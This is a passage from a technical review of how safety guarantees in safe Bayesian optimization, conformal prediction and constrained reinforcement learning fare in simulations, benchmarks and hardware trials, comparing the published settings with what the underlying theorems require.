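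The band is the weaker point. Its multiplier does not need a norm bound, because Wachi and colleagues assume that the cost is a random draw from the Gaussian process. They support this assumption with a theorem that the gap between target and actual returns approaches such a draw as the data grow, apart from a small bias. The theorem also determines the kernel, but the experiments use a different, standard kernel with lengthscales set by hand, for example 5 for the cost in every task. They acknowledge that an accurate model is not always feasible and that "a small number of unsafe deployments may occur".

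### The theorem as a guide to design

Researchers often defend these gaps by saying the theorem guides the design. Achiam and colleagues call CPO a principled approximation of the guaranteed algorithm. Vignola and colleagues write that their bound has to cover a very general class of problems, and far fewer samples were enough in practice.

The defense is reasonable when it comes to the choice of mechanism. The proof by Vignola and colleagues gives a reason for a policy to be safe under many guesses at the dynamics, not just the average one. In their tests, a version that used only the average broke the cost limit in both simulated tasks, and the full method did not. The worst case in the proof may also be very different from a pendulum or a cart.

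But the number 30 did not come from the theorem, which gives no probability of safety for that number. With a δ of 0.05, the theorem would guarantee that at least 90% of learning runs stay within the limit throughout. The experiments had five runs per task. Even if all five were safe and the costs were measured without error, that result would occur about one time in twenty if the true failure rate were 45%. Supporting the 90% figure with 95% confidence would take 29 safe runs in a row, and the result would apply only to that task and those settings.

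## Simulations that count failures when the truth is known

A proof shows when a guarantee holds, but not how often it fails when a user breaks one of its conditions. Simulations can measure that failure rate because the experimenters choose the true function or hold the true labels, so they can count every violation. For safe Bayesian optimization, Fiedler and colleagues produced the most thorough counts by running SafeOpt and its variants millions of times on artificial functions.

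### How often the band misses the function

Their first test checked only the confidence band, without the search. They drew 100 random functions of a single input between 0 and 1, each with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.14. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets, each with 100 measurements at random inputs and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Gaussian process had the right kernel and noise level, and only the confidence multiplier was wrong, fixed at 2. A data set counted as a failure if the function left the band at any point on a fine grid.

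On average, the band failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The standard deviation would be only about 45, from chance alone, if every function had the same 27% failure rate, and about 4,450 if the band always failed for some functions and never for the rest. The measured value is close to the second figure, so failure rates differ greatly between functions. It follows from the published mean and standard deviation that the band failed in more than half of the data sets for at least 17 of the 100 functions, and that at least two thirds of the functions had failure rates below 20% or above 80%.

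The average of 27% is therefore typical of hardly any individual function. An engineer has one machine with one function, for which a beta of 2 will probably be either nearly always adequate or nearly always inadequate. Repeating the experiment on the same machine would not average out the risk. The spread also means that the million data sets provide only 100 independent observations of what matters most, the function itself. Another draw of 100 functions could easily have given an average between about 20% and 35%.

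### Unsafe trials in SafeOpt

Since a band failure does not always lead to an unsafe trial, Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that much of the range was unsafe, and gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope.

On one function with a norm of 10, SafeOpt with a beta of 2 made at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With beta from the Abbasi-Yadkori formula, the true norm and a failure probability of 0.01, no run was unsafe. When the formula used a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the nominal upper bound on the failure probability was still 1%.

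They chose this function because it produced many violations. They argue that the guarantee has to hold for every function with the stated norm, so a single counterexample refutes it. This is correct, and with 10,000 runs the count is not due to chance. But 28.62% is the rate for the worst of 100 functions, not for a typical one. Their summary of all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each, gives both the worst and the typical rate.

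| Setting | Unsafe runs, worst function | Unsafe runs, average | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant beta of 2 | 28.62% | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm set to 2.5 | 13.38% | 0.859% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, norm set to 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, beta of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

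Final performance is 0% for a result at the safety threshold and 100% for the best possible result.

At least 14 functions must have had some unsafe runs, since an average of 3.95% of runs were unsafe and no function had more than 28.62%.

The theorem guarantees that at most 1% of runs are unsafe on each function separately. In the row for a norm of 2.5, the rate on one function was more than 13%, although the average across all functions was only 0.859%. A reader who saw only that average would have concluded that the wrong norm did no harm.

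The correct norm removed the violations, but almost a third of the runs never started, presumably because the band at the starting points was too wide for SafeOpt to admit anything new. Doubling the norm to 20, which is still valid and a modest error for a quantity that nobody can measure, raised this to more than two thirds. These failed starts help explain why practitioners prefer a beta of 2, which also found slightly better results on average and caused few or no violations on most functions.

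The valid formula was also very conservative. None of the 10,000 runs was unsafe, so the true rate of unsafe runs on the chosen function is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, far less than the 1% the user had allowed. A smaller multiplier would probably have met the 1% target on these functions.

LoSBO had no violations on the same functions with the same beta of 2, but in a simulation the experimenters can supply a correct Lipschitz constant and noise limit.

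### Wrong norms and kernels in other tests

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a function with a norm of 5 under a rougher kernel from the Matérn family. SafeOpt made unsafe trials when the norm was set to 1, and it stayed safe but did not find the optimum in the available trials when the norm was set to 25. This illustration uses a single function, so it gives no failure rate, but the pattern agrees with the larger study.

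They also tried SafeOpt on six simulated control tasks, including a pole on a cart, a lunar lander and a running robot. In each task, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning, altered the simulator (for example, by adding wind), and then let SafeOpt adjust the policy's actions by a constant amount. A small norm led to frequent violations, including lander crashes, while a large norm mostly led to cautious exploration or an early stop. In the two tasks with the most numbers to adjust, six and eight, even the small norm hardly explored, because the grid of candidates was too coarse. The absence of violations in such a task is therefore weak evidence that a norm is safe. Nobody knows the true norms of these reward functions, so "small" and "large" are only relative to each other.

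Errors in the kernel gave less uniform results. Fiedler and colleagues tested a Matérn kernel with a lengthscale four times too long and with the norm, noise and Lipschitz constant all correct. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, because the average over all functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst one. If the 943 is correct, the average is at most 9.43%. Whichever figure is correct, at least one function had a violation rate far above the promised 1%, so a wrong lengthscale alone can cause unsafe trials.

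A lengthscale five times too short slowed the search more than the long one did, but they give no count of violations for it.

Fiedler and colleagues also tested the wrong kernel family, modeling functions from a Matérn kernel with a squared exponential kernel of the same lengthscale. In theory this is a serious error, because over a continuous range a typical Matérn function has no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel. Yet the search behaved essentially the same as with the right kernel. They suspect that the lengthscale matters more than the family. Because the comparison concerns search performance, it does not show that the error was harmless.

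### Random functions and real machines

The random functions in these tests differ from a real machine's score in ways that could make the failure rates too high or too low.

The generators scatter bumps over the whole range in the same way, so the safe region is as rough as the unsafe one, whereas Tokmak and colleagues expect real systems to be roughest where they are unsafe. Their example is a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999 it slowly settles, and with 1.0001 it drifts away without limit. A controller's score may change gradually over all the settings an engineer has tried and then collapse just beyond them. On such a function, the measurements give little warning, and a beta of 2 could do worse than it did on the random functions.

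The failure rate in a simulation also depends on which functions the generator tends to produce, even when they all have the same norm. Fiedler and colleagues used two methods to generate functions with a norm of exactly 10. One produced bumpier functions that were harder for the confidence band, and SafeOpt with the valid formula performed slightly worse on them.

Tokmak and colleagues face a stronger version of this problem because they estimate the norm from data. In a test on 200 artificial functions, their estimate was too low for two, well within the 10% their theory allows. But they make the estimate by comparing the measurements with random functions, and the theory assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of those random functions. An engineer's machine could violate this assumption, but the test functions could hardly do so because they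 were built in much the same way as the random functions.

The search was also easier than many real ones. In their main comparisons, Fiedler and colleagues used a single input, made 20 trials per run, and started each run in the same safe interval as the function's maximum. An engineer tuning six gains does not know whether a safe path connects the starting point to the best setting.

Running more simulations on the same functions doesn't make up for testing only a limited number of them. With the correct norm, none of the 100 functions had violations, but that result alone would be consistent with violations on up to 3% of the functions the generator can produce. The proof rules out frequent violations on the untested functions, but there is no such proof for a constant beta of 2.

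### Tuning and calibrating on the same images

Experiments on conformal prediction don't need an artificial function, because researchers can hold back labeled images and count how often the prediction sets miss the true label. Zeng and colleagues tested seven tuning methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using a standard image classifier, 1,000 calibration examples and a target coverage of 90%. To measure the tuning bias, they ran each method twice, once with separate data for tuning and calibration and once with the same data for both.

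The bias was negligible for five of the seven methods. Two of the five adjust a penalty on labels that the classifier ranks low. A third searches for the best mixture of three scores in steps of 0.1, which gives 66 candidates. For a finite list of that size, the proven limit on the bias is about 6 percentage points, far more than the bias observed. The other two of the five are temperature scaling, which has one parameter, and C-Adapter, which adds a trainable layer to the classifier.

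The exceptions were vector scaling, which has two parameters per class, and a fine-tuned version of conformal training. Conformal training trains a network to produce small prediction sets, and the fine-tuned version trains only an added final layer. Zeng and colleagues retested these methods with 2,500 calibration examples on CIFAR-100 and 5,000 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Tuning method | Bias on CIFAR-100 | Bias on ImageNet |
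|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.14 points | 0.04 points |
| Vector scaling | 1.13 points | 6.63 points |
| Fine-tuned conformal training | 5.5 points | 21.3 points |
| The same, keeping the order of labels | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |

If the ImageNet figures are shortfalls, a user who asked for 90% coverage would get about 83% with vector scaling and 69% with conformal training, so nearly a third of the conformal training sets would omit the true label. The biases below 0.2 points are too small to distinguish from zero, since an average over 30 calibration sets of this size would vary by about 0.1 points by chance.

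The bias of fine-tuned conformal training is described as "generally small" in a chart caption in the paper's appendix, which is hard to reconcile with 5.5 and 21.3 points. The size of the bias may depend heavily on details of the training.

An experiment on ImageNet tested what drives the bias by freezing some of vector scaling's 2,000 parameters. With 6,000 calibration examples, increasing the number of free parameters from 1,200 to 2,000 raised the bias by more than half. With all parameters free, increasing the number of examples from 6,000 to 10,000 cut the bias by about half.

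Both changes are larger than the 29% rise and 23% fall that would have occurred if the bias followed the theory's square-root formula exactly. They are closer to the 67% rise and 40% fall expected if the bias were proportional to the ratio of parameters to examples. This ratio also fits the table, where vector scaling had five times as many parameters per example on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100 and its bias was almost six times as large. This doesn't contradict the formula, which is only an upper limit. But if the bias follows the ratio more closely, it shrinks faster than the proof suggests as a user collects more data.

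The number of parameters only partly explains the bias. The last row of the table uses the same conformal training but requires the tuned network to rank each image's labels in the same order as before. This constraint cut the bias on ImageNet from 21.3 points to 0.02. It does not fix the order of scores between different images, so the proof that order-preserving adjustments are harmless does not apply directly. Still, the constraint seems to have removed nearly all the freedom that let the layer fit the calibration examples.

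These tests isolate the effect of tuning because calibration and test images come from the same collection. Any loss from a change in the data would be in addition to the tuning bias.

### Coverage after selecting a set or a model

Hegazy and colleagues measured what happens when a user picks among several finished predictors. Among other methods, they tested the direct approach of Yang and Kuchibhotla, which keeps the model with the smallest average prediction sets on the calibration data and makes no correction. On artificial data with 400 calibration examples, its coverage fell below the 90% target. They report no such shortfall on three real data sets (house prices, bicycle rentals and the age of shellfish). They made the tests deliberately difficult by training each model on only part of the input space, so that different models would do well in different places.

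Hegazy and colleagues tested picking a set separately for each input by simulating their example of independent predictors that return either everything or an empty set. Their selection rule favors small sets, but only up to a fixed limit. In one setting, it could choose any predictor at most 7.4 times as often as a rule that ignored the sets. With many predictors, the miss rate after selection was almost 7.4 times that of each predictor alone, so a miss rate of 1.35% would become nearly 10%.

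A 2026 comparison by Wu and colleagues measures how much prediction sets and intervals grow when a method reuses calibration data with a safeguard. The methods they compare against use the same data to search for small sets and to certify them, and add a safety margin to compensate. Their own method searches on separate data and needs no margin. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, separating the data reduced the average set from 26.52 labels to 25.26. On a diabetes data set, it reduced the average interval width from 2.098 to 1.914, or 9%. Coverage with the separate data stayed close to the target.

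However, the methods with the margin are designed to give good coverage on nearly every calibration set, while the separate split guarantees it only on average. Some of the difference in size therefore comes from this stricter goal rather than from the harm caused by reuse.

### Why the cost differs so much

Tuning one number lowered coverage by 0.04 points in one experiment and made 28.62% of runs unsafe in another. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a SafeOpt run counts as unsafe if any of its trials is. If a run has 20 independent, equally risky trials, 28.62% per run corresponds to about 1.7% per trial. A valid conformal predictor with 90% coverage would miss at least one label among 20 patients 88% of the time. It is fairer to compare each result with what the method promised. Temperature scaling left the miss rate at practically the allowed 10%, while a beta of 2 made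 28.62% of runs on one function unsafe, when a valid beta allows only 1%.

The difference comes from how each method uses the tuned number. A conformal threshold is computed from the scores of a thousand or more examples, and a single parameter can do little to make all of them unrepresentative of the next one. In SafeOpt, beta stands in for knowledge about unmeasured inputs, and no data correct it before the trial. SafeOpt also chooses its own trials, whereas an error in a conformal threshold has no effect on which patient comes next. SafeOpt prefers trials that could enlarge the safe set, and if the lower edge of its band is too high near the border, those trials are the most likely to be unsafe.

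Someone who has tuned a conformal score on the calibration data can estimate how much coverage was lost with a few hundred fresh labeled examples, before anyone relies on the prediction sets. But to estimate the failure rate of a beta of 2 on a real machine, an engineer would have to run the unsafe trials and count them.

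## Constraint violations measured in reinforcement learning benchmarks

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) was first tested by its own developers, on tasks they had chosen. Benchmarks give every algorithm the same tasks and cost limit. Much of the evidence on constraint violations comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) and its successors, which simulate robots moving among hazards.

### Robots, costs and seeds

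In a typical Safety Gym task, a robot drives to a series of goals across a floor with danger zones. It earns reward for approaching a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it does something unsafe. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the simulator rearranges the layout each time, so the robot cannot memorize a safe route. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode, which allows unsafe behavior in 2.5% of steps.

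A training run might last 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A number called the seed determines the random choices that affect the layouts, the robot's actions and the policy network's starting values. Researchers repeat the training with several seeds, each of which produces a different policy, and usually publish the average cost over all of them.

Newer benchmarks run faster and allow more repetition. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and tested each final policy on 128 episodes. None of the seven safe methods they compared was best on every task.

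### How CPO fell behind simpler methods

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on 18 Safety Gym tasks, using three seeds per task. Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper.

A Lagrangian method subtracts the cost from the reward at a price called the multiplier, which it adjusts after each batch of episodes:

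new multiplier = max( 0, old multiplier + learning rate × (average cost − limit) )

With a learning rate of 0.035 and a limit of 25, an average cost of 50 raises the multiplier by 0.875. The multiplier keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, then starts to fall. Unlike CPO, the method has no theorem that bounds the cost after each update.

Ray and colleagues calculated a violation score by dividing each run's excess over the limit by that of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the limit. A score of 0 means every run met the limit, and 1 means the method exceeded it by as much as PPO did.

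| Method | Violation score | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 |
| PPO with a multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) | 0.026 | 0.240 |
| TRPO, a related algorithm, with a multiplier | 0.018 | 0.331 |

On a task where PPO's cost was 100, these scores would mean a cost of about 70 for CPO and 27 for PPO-Lagrangian. But the safer methods lost most of the reward. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation score of only 0.021, but its reward was zero. CPO's violation score on those tasks was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's.

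Ray and colleagues blamed "approximation errors in CPO" and inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They did not test this explanation by removing the errors one at a time. They also left out the learned safety margin used in the original CPO experiments, which could account for part of the gap. They warned that their hand-tuned settings might not show any method at its best. The result does not contradict CPO's theorem, which allows large overshoots and does not cover the approximations in the code.

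CPO has done better in other tests. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it stayed safe during training on obstacle-avoidance problems, while a method with a multiplier had significant violations. The methods' ranking therefore depends on the task and the settings.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared a new method with eleven others on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table shows, for each of six methods, the number of tasks on which its reported cost was above the limit.

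| Method | How it enforces the limit | Tasks over the limit | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | Multiplier, plus a correction that depends on how sharply the cost responds to policy changes | 0 of 9 | 24.5 |
| EPO | Penalty set by a separate network | 1 of 9 | 25.2 |
| C-TRPO | Trust region reshaped to contain only safe policies | 3 of 9 | 34.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 4 of 9 | 30.5 |
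| CPPO-PID | Multiplier that also reacts to the current excess and its trend | 4 of 9 | 32.7 |
| IPO | Penalty that grows steeply near the limit | 8 of 9 | 34.7 |

CPO exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, with costs of 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3, and had a cost of 25.0 on the fourth. Some of the other methods' violations are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors CSPO somewhat, because Belouadah and colleagues used different values of its main setting for navigation and locomotion but kept each competitor's settings the same throughout.

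Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had no new algorithm to promote in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on eight tasks, with ten seeds and two cost limits per task, which gives 16 comparisons. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the limit in four of them, by at most 11%. CPPO-PID's average cost exceeded the limit in seven, including one navigation task where it was 27.5 against a limit of 10.

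This result is surprising because the method was meant to control costs better. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced it because an ordinary multiplier reacts late, so costs swing above and below the limit during training. But the method has three constants, and Spoor and colleagues tested only one combination of them.

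### Settings that move the cost

Belouadah and colleagues tried four starting values and four learning rates for the multiplier. With PPO-Lagrangian, a large starting value often made the policy too cautious, and a small one could cause long periods of violation. The learning rate affected how widely PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung. CSPO was less sensitive to both settings, though a starting value of 0.1 still reduced its reward. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used OmniSafe software, gives a similar warning about both settings.

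A starting value for the multiplier that works well in one program may work badly in another. A starting value of 0.1 made CSPO too cautious, but Spoor and colleagues started at 1.0 without this problem. Their code rescales the reward and cost signals so that the two have equal influence when the multiplier is 1.

There is less evidence about trust region size, although CPO's theoretical overshoot depends on it. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.01 for CPO on every task. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* also kept CPO at its default of 0.01, but tuned some of the other methods. Neither comparison shows how much a smaller region would reduce CPO's excess cost.

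Training with a stricter cost limit than the one that matters can add a safety margin, but it can also reduce reward. In results from Spoor and colleagues on the PointGoal task, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 25.5 and a reward of 22.8 when trained with a limit of 25, compared with a cost of 9.1 and a reward of 6.6 when trained with a limit of 10. With CPPO-PID, the cost was above 25 even with a training limit of 10. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly warns that too low a limit can hurt performance without making the policy safer.

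Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, calculate the margin instead of guessing it. They run E copies of the simulator at once and estimate the average cost from them. To allow for sampling error, they require the estimate to be below the limit by at least

S √( 2 ln(2/δ) / E ) + 7 R ln(2/δ) / ( 3(E − 1) )

where S is the standard deviation of the copies' cost estimates, R is their largest possible value and δ is the failure probability. With 4,096 copies, an S of 60, an R of 1,000 and a δ of 5%, the margin is 4.7, so the estimated cost must be at most 20.3. With 100 copies, the margin would be about 103, and no policy could pass.

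The theorem also requires a second margin, because the copies may begin a batch in situations that an earlier policy created. It assumes this margin is large enough, but the program estimates the margin with a learned model. The 5% error rate applies to each check separately, so a run with 500 checks could contain 25 wrong approvals on average.

### Averages that hide unsafe runs

Suppose ten seeds produce six policies with a cost of 15 and four with a cost of 38. The average is 24.2, so a paper would report that the method meets the limit of 25. But an operator who trains one policy has a 40% chance of getting one that breaks the limit.

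An average cost within the limit can conceal runs that exceed it, as Spoor and colleagues point out. In one of their comparisons, CPPO-PID had an average cost of 24.85 with a standard deviation of 8.39 over ten seeds, which they counted as meeting the limit of 25. At least one of the ten runs must have exceeded the limit, since ten costs of at most 25 could not average 24.85 and vary that much. If the costs were roughly normally distributed, about half of the runs exceeded it. A multiplier makes such violations likely even when it works as designed, because it pushes the cost towards the limit rather than safely below it.

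The choice of average can make the problem worse. Belouadah and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Researchers like it because one extreme run cannot distort a comparison, but in a safety test that run may be the one that matters. Five runs with costs of 20, 20, 20, 20 and 60 have a mean of 28 and an interquartile mean of 20.

The violation score from 2019 handles this better because it counts a run below the limit as zero, so safe runs cannot cancel out unsafe ones. In the example with ten seeds, the average excess would be 5.2. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by reporting the share of safe episodes for the worst seed.

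Costs also vary between episodes, which an average hides. In a car navigation task from *Saute RL* (2022), CPO's average cost was 16.75, but a tenth of the costs were 53 or higher. A limit on expected cost permits this, as in the warehouse robot example.

### Violations spent on tuning

The final policy's cost also omits what happened during training. CSPO's final policies met the limit on all nine tasks, but its training runs exceeded the limit in an average of 13 to 123 of their 500 rounds, depending on the task. For this reason, Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the average cost over all of training. But *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the final policies.

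Even a count of unsafe steps over a whole training run leaves out the earlier runs used to choose the settings. Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings, running each for 10,000 episodes with an average of 40 unsafe steps per episode. The search then takes 8 million unsafe steps. The engineer trains a new policy with the best setting for another 10,000 episodes, averaging 30 unsafe steps per episode, which adds 300,000. A paper that reports every unsafe step in this last run would still omit 96% of the total. The omitted steps do no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot they could include thousands of collisions.

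Large hyperparameter searches are common. To find the best fixed multiplier for each task, Spoor and colleagues trained policies with 25 values and ten seeds per value, or 250 runs per task. Policies trained with the selected multipliers still exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 comparisons. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) used an automated search to tune each method separately for each benchmark. The "total costs" it reports cover five seeds of the tuned methods but not the search.

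Tuning can also make the reported cost too low. Suppose all 20 settings have a true average cost of 26, and each measurement has a standard error of 2. The lowest of the 20 measurements will typically be about 22, so the winning setting appears to meet the limit although none does. Repeating the runs with new seeds would reveal the error. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reduces this error by rerunning the leading candidates with 30 seeds before choosing between them, but this adds trial runs.

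### From a benchmark to a guarantee

Benchmark results can disprove a claim that a particular program keeps its cost below 25 on a particular task, but they cannot prove that it will do so elsewhere. Even on the same task, a few seeds give limited evidence. If ten runs all meet the limit, the true share of runs that break it could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Testing each policy on more episodes does not show how much results vary between training seeds. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* tests each of ten policies on 1,000 episodes, which measures those ten precisely but gives little evidence of how a policy trained with an eleventh seed would perform. Repeated runs can differ widely. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), costs differed by more than a factor of two at some point in training in four of five pairs of repeated runs.

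The benchmark and the theorem may also define cost differently. CPO's theorem concerns discounted cost, in which later steps count for less, while Safety Gym adds up the unsafe steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, 25 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of about 22 if they come at the start of an episode, about 2.5 if they are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, and almost zero if they come at the very end. A policy could therefore take hundreds of unsafe steps per episode and fail the benchmark, yet still satisfy the theorem's condition with a discounted limit of 25.

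## Settings used in published code and field trials

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers directly on hardware. In 16 of them, researchers aimed for safe exploration, on systems that included quadrotors, motor drives, a legged robot and a free-electron laser.

Fiedler and colleagues write that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of used a heuristic instead of a valid confidence band, and therefore lost its guarantee. They name five papers, and three of the groups that wrote them also appear in the review, with trials on a quadrotor, a rotary pendulum and the free-electron laser. Sui and colleagues did not report the exact settings of their original SafeOpt experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from the descriptions that the experiments also used a heuristic.

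Readers can spot such a change only if the authors disclose it. The table below compares seven papers, three of which are introduced here. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2023) studies problems in which risk can only rise as one input, such as a motor's torque, increases. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents S.S. Explorer, a method for robots whose movements are partly random. *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) speeds up a form of conformal prediction that aims for the right coverage both overall and in each region of the data.

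| Paper | Method and system | Setting used | What the theorem asks for | What the authors say about the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* | SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant; real quadrotor | Beta of 2; lengthscales set by hand | Beta of at least B plus a noise term | Nothing; the abstract promises safety |
| Turchetta and colleagues | SafeMDP; simulated Mars rover | Beta of 2; no Lipschitz constant | Beta from SafeOpt's formula | They chose beta for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run |
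| Losalka and Scarlett | M-SafeUCB; artificial functions and a simulated pendulum | Trainable lengthscales and variance | One fixed kernel with a valid B | The supplement states the setting but not its effect |
| Shinde and colleagues | S.S. Explorer; simulated rover, simulated and real robot arms | Fixed beta, or one that shrinks to 1.45 | Beta that follows a schedule | Earlier papers show that a fixed beta is enough |
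| Vignola and colleagues | Random models of the dynamics; simulations and a model race car | 30 models | A number that grows steeply with B | Far fewer models were enough in practice |
| Wachi and colleagues | Tuning of two targets; simulated tasks | Lipschitz constant of zero; standard kernel | A valid constant and a particular kernel | A few unsafe deployments may occur |
| Liu and colleagues | SpeedCP; artificial data, molecules, brain scans and paper abstracts | Two kernel settings tuned on the calibration data | Settings chosen on separate data | Coverage may be slightly biased; they tested this |

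### Thirty flights with a beta of 2

The quadrotor trial was the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot. SafeOpt tuned two gains that controlled how a small commercial drone moved to a position one meter away during five-second test flights. The candidates were 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The researchers set both lengthscales to 0.05 and the prior standard deviation to 5% of the starting controller's cost. They report that none of the 30 flights used unsafe gains.

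The theorem would have required a much larger beta. A function's norm is at least its largest absolute value divided by the prior standard deviation. If a crash only doubled the starting controller's cost, the score there would be about 20 prior standard deviations below zero, so the norm bound B would have to be at least 20. With a failure probability of 1%, noise would add another 3 to 4. The researchers do not discuss this difference. They describe beta as setting the confidence interval "we want to achieve", and write in the abstract that SafeOpt tunes the controller "while guaranteeing safety".

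The model's other settings help explain why a beta of 2 was enough. For gains far from any it had tested, the model predicted a performance of 0, which was also the safety threshold. Any positive beta put the lower edge of the confidence band below the threshold there, so SafeOpt could not jump straight to distant gains that would crash the quadrotor. The range of each gain was also 14 lengthscales wide, so each flight changed the predictions for only a small part of it. Beta therefore mattered mainly near the border of the safe set, where it limited how far SafeOpt could move beyond tested gains. The researchers note that ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with both gains at 0.1, which makes the quadrotor unstable.

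The trial also used a stricter definition of "unsafe" than a crash. The researchers apparently meant to set the threshold at a cost 5% above the starting controller's, though their printed formula reverses the sign of this margin and would make the starting controller unsafe. Gains near the threshold would have made the quadrotor fly only slightly worse. But the researchers assumed measurement noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the starting cost, twice the margin. If the noise was that large, a single flight could not show which side of the threshold a pair of gains was on.

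### Lengthscales that change during the run

Losalka and Scarlett prove their theorems with Chowdhury and Gopalan's beta, which assumes the same kernel throughout. In their experiments, they let the software refit the lengthscales and variance as results arrived, constrained only by a prior broad enough to allow roughly sevenfold changes in either direction. They set the initial variance from the function's values at two random safe inputs. If those values were close, the initial confidence band would be very narrow.

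Refitting was less of a problem in this simulation than on a real machine, because the measurements had no noise. Any beta at least as large as the function's norm under the current kernel would therefore be valid. But each refit changes that norm, and the supplement contains no sign of a check that beta stayed large enough.

They also compared their method with SafeOpt. They computed SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant from the true function, which they call the "best case", and also tested values two to five times too small. They write that, in practice, users have to tune the constant together with beta.

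### A fixed beta with a citation

Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires beta to follow a schedule, but write that two earlier papers show a fixed beta is "sufficient". One of these is the SafeMDP paper, whose theorem does not cover the beta of 2 used in its Mars simulation. A reader who relies on the citation could mistake one successful simulation for a proof.

Shinde and colleagues do not give the value of their fixed beta. In a second version, they multiply beta by 0.99 whenever the robot finds nowhere new to explore, down to a lower limit of 1.45. At that limit, a state that only just passes the safety test has a 7% chance of being unsafe, even if the Gaussian process is exactly right. They acknowledge that lowering beta trades safety for progress.

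The experiments tested both versions on a simulated rover that had to reach a goal without entering craters or other hazards, with 425 runs per method.

| Version | Runs that reached the goal | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed beta | 299 (70.35%) | 29 (6.82%) |
| Shrinking beta | 376 (88.47%) | 42 (9.88%) |

An earlier method that ignores the randomness of the robot's movements had violations in about half its runs, so S.S. Explorer was a large improvement. But a violation rate of almost 7% is hard to reconcile with the statement that a fixed beta is enough. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

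Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations and failed runs mainly to poor kernel settings, though they do not separate the effect of these settings from that of beta. The simulated hazards also break the theorem's assumptions, because in the published formula each hazard's danger value jumps to zero at a fixed distance from its center. A function with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant and no finite norm under their kernel, so no beta could satisfy the theorem in the version with continuous positions.

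In a further experiment, the researchers fitted lengthscales to dense measurements of the whole terrain, which a real rover could not collect without entering the hazards. These lengthscales were short and made the robot very cautious, so the researchers also tried slightly longer ones, which allowed more exploration but reduced the safety margin.

### Tuning SpeedCP on the calibration data

SpeedCP has two main settings: the width of a kernel and a penalty that controls how smoothly the threshold varies between inputs. The algorithm, as Liu and colleagues describe it, chooses both on a separate data set so that the conformal guarantee remains valid. In their experiments, however, they chose both by cross-validation on the calibration data, because setting aside more data would have made the results less stable in small samples. They report this choice in the main text and in an appendix,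 where they acknowledge that it can introduce some bias.

They also compared using all 300 calibration examples for both tuning and calibration with using half for each. Over 50 simulated data sets, coverage and set size were similar, and they describe the difference as a slight overestimation of coverage. This is consistent with the small tuning bias that Zeng and colleagues found for most methods with few parameters.

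The experiment could have missed a small bias. With a linear prediction model, SpeedCP's sets missed the true value 10.5% of the time on average over 50 data sets. The miss rate typically varied by 7 percentage points between data sets, so that average has a standard error of about one point.

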